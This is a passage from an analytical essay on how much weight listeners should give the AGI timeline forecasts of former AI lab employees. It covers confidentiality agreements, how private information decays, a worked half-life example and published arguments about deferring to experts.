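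In an open letter that Saunders attached to his Senate testimony, current and former employees of frontier AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They wanted to take concerns about risk to regulators, independent organisations and the public, but they accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets. An unreleased training method is a trade secret, so even if every company had agreed to these requests, a former employee probably still couldn't have published the method that made her expect AGI in 2028.

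Toner suggested independent auditors as a middle ground between secrecy and full disclosure. A company would show them confidential information, and they would check whether its claims were true. In principle, an auditor could also check a former employee's information, by confirming that the model she described exists or that her old lab has since abandoned it. But the lab would have to cooperate, and it might not want to help a critic.

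A former insider can partly check for herself whether her inside knowledge has become public, because she will often recognise what she saw when it turns up in a paper or a product. Listeners can ask her whether anything she relied on is still secret. She may be able to answer without revealing what it is, though a strict agreement could forbid even this.

Readers have some reason to be sceptical of secrets that nobody can check. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay from December 2024, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recalled that insiders had long hinted that other people would agree with them if they had the same information. They wrote that when whistleblowers came forward, they turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. The essay makes an exception for what whistleblowers revealed about OpenAI's safety processes, which was new.

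The whistleblowers' silence is weaker evidence than it looks. They may have kept quiet because of the same agreements they were complaining about, and it is hard to tell someone who is keeping a secret from someone who has none. It is probably sensible to give an uncheckable secret a little weight while it is fresh, and none once it is old enough that someone else would probably have found it.

### Information and judgement

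A former insider loses the extra credit for access as her information ages, but keeps whatever credit she has earned as a forecaster. Similarly, a doctor who leaves a hospital no longer sees her patients' latest test results, but can still interpret any they show her. Someone who left OpenAI five years ago may well read today's public evidence better than most people who have never trained a model.

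But having worked at OpenAI doesn't prove that she reads it well. Worsnip's philosophical survey, *Deference to Experts*, separates people the public treats as experts from people who are reliably right. The second group deserves more trust but is harder to identify. He cites an argument by the philosophers Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen that you can check an expert's record only if you have another way of knowing the truth, in which case you hardly need the expert.

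Forecasts partly escape this problem, because anyone can see whether a company released a model by June. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* describes simulated communities, built on real people's probability judgements, whose members gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. They did this without being told who was an expert, and learned faster when they shared reputations. Such learning needs questions with known answers. AGI has too few of these, which Sarma and colleagues list among the field's main weaknesses. Until there are more, the best available test of a former insider's judgement is how her shorter-range predictions turned out.

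Her judgement may also be biased towards expecting AGI too soon. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that, in one dataset of predictions, the median person working on AGI was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside it. Greater expertise could explain the gap, as AI Impacts acknowledges, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it. If optimism helped draw her to a lab, she will probably still be optimistic after she leaves.

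### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a former insider predicts AGI in 2028 and the public evidence points to 2034. On the day she leaves, a listener gives the private part of her forecast a weight of 0.4, which then halves every h months. After t months the weight is

w = 0.4 × (1/2)^(t/h)

and the combined date is

2028w + 2034(1 − w) = 2034 − 6w

All these numbers are invented, and averaging two dates is a crude way to combine forecasts, but the example shows how much the result depends on h. The table gives the weight and, in brackets, how much earlier than 2034 the combined date falls.

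| Time since she left | h = 2.5 months | h = 12 months | h = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.40 (29 months) | 0.40 (29 months) | 0.40 (29 months) |
| 6 months | 0.08 (5 months) | 0.28 (20 months) | 0.34 (24 months) |
| 12 months | 0.01 (1 month) | 0.20 (14 months) | 0.28 (20 months) |
| 24 months | Under 0.001 (about a day) | 0.10 (7 months) | 0.20 (14 months) |

Her forecast moves the date from the start of 2034 to August 2031 on the day she leaves. A year later, the combined date is the end of November 2033 if the half-life h is 2.5 months, October 2032 if it is 12 months, and April 2032 if it is 24 months. Listeners could ignore her access at that point and lose almost nothing if the half-life is 2.5 months, but if it is 24 months, her access would still bring the date forward by more than a year and a half.

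No study has measured h. The shortest value in the table comes from Buck's estimate of how large an employee's advantage is, not how long it lasts. To measure h, somebody would have to collect many predictions on the same questions from people who had recently left and from comparable outsiders, then see how the difference in accuracy changed over several years.

A single half-life, h, is also too simple because some kinds of knowledge lose value faster than others. Suppose half of the initial weight comes from her knowledge of models and halves every 2.5 months, while the other half comes from her knowledge of computing plans and halves every 24 months. After a year the total weight is about 0.15, nearly all of it from the computing plans. A single half-life calculated from that first year would be about eight months, which would give a weight of about 0.055 a year later. The actual weight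 would be 0.10, because most of what remains after the first year decays slowly.

The formula so far gives no weight to her judgement. Suppose a listener also gives her date a permanent weight of 0.2 because she has forecast well before. A year after she leaves, with h at 2.5, her forecast brings the combined date forward by about 15 months, 14 from her judgement and one from her access. On these numbers, it matters far more to find out whether she forecasts well than what she saw.

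Even on the researcher's last day at the lab, the formula gives public evidence more than half the weight. *Local Trust*, a post about deference, explains why this can make sense even when the other person is the better forecaster. In its example, Alice is better than you at predicting the weather and puts the chance of some event at 75%, but your best estimate after hearing this is 70%, because you know something she hasn't taken into account. The post also argues that trust should depend on the topic, so a listener might start with a weight well above 0.4 for the researcher's claim about her lab's next release and well below 0.4 for her prediction of a date in the 2030s.

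### Three statements

Access matters most for claims like "the next model is much better." A researcher who left last week and has used the model knows something important that outsiders don't. With any such claim, it is still worth asking what the model was better at, and whether the researcher used it or only knew that it was bigger.

Industry leaders had been promising that bigger models would keep bringing progress. Then, in late 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, as Narayanan and colleagues recount. They suggest several possible reasons why the labs hadn't released the larger models they had trained, including technical trouble during training and improvements too small to impress anyone. An employee who left in the summer of 2024 could have known a real secret, that her lab was training a much larger model,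 and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

A year after an AI researcher leaves, the model that was next when she left will usually be public or obsolete. Listeners can then try the current models themselves and treat her forecast as an ordinary outside view.

A former insider's claim that leaders privately fear something is about people, so it can stay useful for longer. But listeners should first check what the leaders have said in public. Toner's 2024 testimony quotes Dario Amodei putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, and Sam Altman describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us". A former employee who reports that these two men are worried adds very little. She would add something if she had heard them give much higher numbers in private, or had seen them ignore the worry when a launch was at stake.

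It also matters whether a source heard insiders' concerns firsthand. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report on the worries of staff at leading AI companies. The report's co-author told TIME that the level of concern was hard to overstate. These fears passed from the employees to the report's authors and then to a journalist before reaching readers. A former insider who heard such concerns directly is a better source, provided she can say when the conversation took place. Even then, a leader's fear of AGI is only weak evidence about when it will arrive, because he could be afraid of it without expecting it before 2040.

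The forecast "human-level AI by 2029" needs the least inside knowledge of the three. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, which Toner gave in 2025 for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the chief executives of the leading companies expected AGI within two to five years, as did top researchers inside and outside those companies. Anyone who read the testimony could have named 2029 without inside knowledge.

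The date is also not extreme by public standards. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, as of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their definition requires general robotic abilities, so they might have given earlier dates for AI that only does office work.

Readers can reasonably start by treating a forecast like this as an ordinary outside view from the day the researcher leaves. Her forecast could deserve more weight if she pointed to a private fact big enough to move the predicted date by years, as OpenAI's early results on reasoning may have been in 2023. Knowing how good the next model is wouldn't normally be enough.

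### Published arguments about deference

Narayanan and colleagues make the most direct published case against deferring to company insiders about the future of AI. They think private information gives insiders an advantage of at most a few months, which is minor in a three-year forecast. Their reason is that many companies are close to the state of the art and some publish their models and findings. They also see as much AI expertise in universities as in industry, and doubt that crudely extrapolating trends requires deep expertise. They consider business and social factors at least as important, such as how far societies would tolerate experiments with self-driving cars on public roads.

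The essay doesn't explain how it arrived at "a few months", but it is itself a small piece of evidence for that estimate. Three outsiders wrote in it that, as far as they knew, no company had yet trained a reasoning model with feedback from tools such as web search, and that this looked like a fairly straightforward problem. OpenAI was already working on tool use, and released it in o3 four months later. The outsiders had publicly identified an important next step that some OpenAI employees knew as a plan.

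80,000 Hours is more willing to listen to insiders. It points out that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of models, and that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, although too optimistic. AI researchers in general have often underestimated progress. In 2022 they expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could by 2024 at the latest.

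This record doesn't show that access helped the leaders. People who are always optimistic look well informed whenever progress is fast, and company leaders had commercial reasons to be optimistic. Narayanan and colleagues point to self-driving cars, where industry insiders were too optimistic for most of a decade.

*Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* argues that no form of deference is neutral, because deferring to lab leaders implicitly gives weight to inside information, while deferring to superforecasters gives weight to track record. Someone who adopts a former insider's predicted date because the insider worked at a lab is therefore assuming that inside information helps to predict events years away. That assumption needs separate justification, and the forecasts made so far give it little support.

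The forecast also depends on which insider you ask. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Their summary gives no figures for this, and language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction. However, Toner also described a wide range of expected dates for AGI inside the labs.

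As Worsnip explains, the philosopher Michael Huemer thinks ordinary people should suspend judgement when experts disagree this much. A layperson is unlikely to settle a question that the experts together can't, and picking the expert whose answer she already likes would be worse. A legislator who has to write a budget can't just suspend judgement, but she can plan for several dates without deciding which former employee to believe.

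### News from old colleagues

A former insider may keep gaining inside knowledge after she leaves. Kokotajlo, for example, still hears about company culture from friends at two labs. If a former insider learns about a new model from friends in June, that knowledge dates from June, however long ago she resigned.

But friends usually pass on incomplete information. Buck writes that the researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. A former employee who relies on such friends will mostly hear what the company doesn't mind outsiders knowing. She will also be repeating someone else's account of a model she hasn't used.

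Buck hears company gossip without working at a lab, so any extra weight a forecast gets for fresh news should depend on the forecaster's contacts. A well-connected outsider may deserve more of that weight than a former insider who has lost touch with her colleagues.

Agreement between former insiders is also weaker evidence when they share contacts. Worsnip cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that a source who just repeats another adds no evidence. If three former OpenAI employees all predict 2028 after talking to the same friend, their agreement may be little better evidence than one forecast. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that experts usually check each other's claims to some extent before repeating them, so the other two forecasts probably add something.

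### Depending on current staff

A more serious objection is that if listeners discount former employees, they will have only current ones to tell them what is happening inside. Current staff know more recent facts, but they have salaries, shares and colleagues to protect, and their employers have an interest in what the public believes about AGI.

Leaving a company doesn't always remove a researcher's financial interest in what they forecast. Narayanan and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. While he was there, the company needed to raise money, which gave him a reason to promote building ever larger models. He later founded Safe Superintelligence, which had far less money, and said that the age of scaling was over. They suggest only that his new position may have influenced him, and he may simply have changed his mind. But he still had investors to convince after he left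 OpenAI.

Listeners can give less weight to a former insider's access without giving more to her old employer. In the numerical example, that weight goes to public evidence. Listeners should ask current staff the same five questions, since their private information will be fresher but just as hard to check. One participant in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* would consider company workers' off-the-record remarks useful but still biased. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they predict, which would make the public less reliant on both former insiders and current staff.

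The discount should also apply only to a former insider's forecasts, not to her account of what happened at the company. The employees who signed the letter in Saunders' testimony described themselves as among the few people who could hold the companies accountable to the public, a role that has little to do with predicting AGI. If a former safety researcher says her manager told her to drop a failed test from a report, her 2028 forecast is no reason to doubt her. Investigators can ask for the report, the test results and the names of the people in the meeting.
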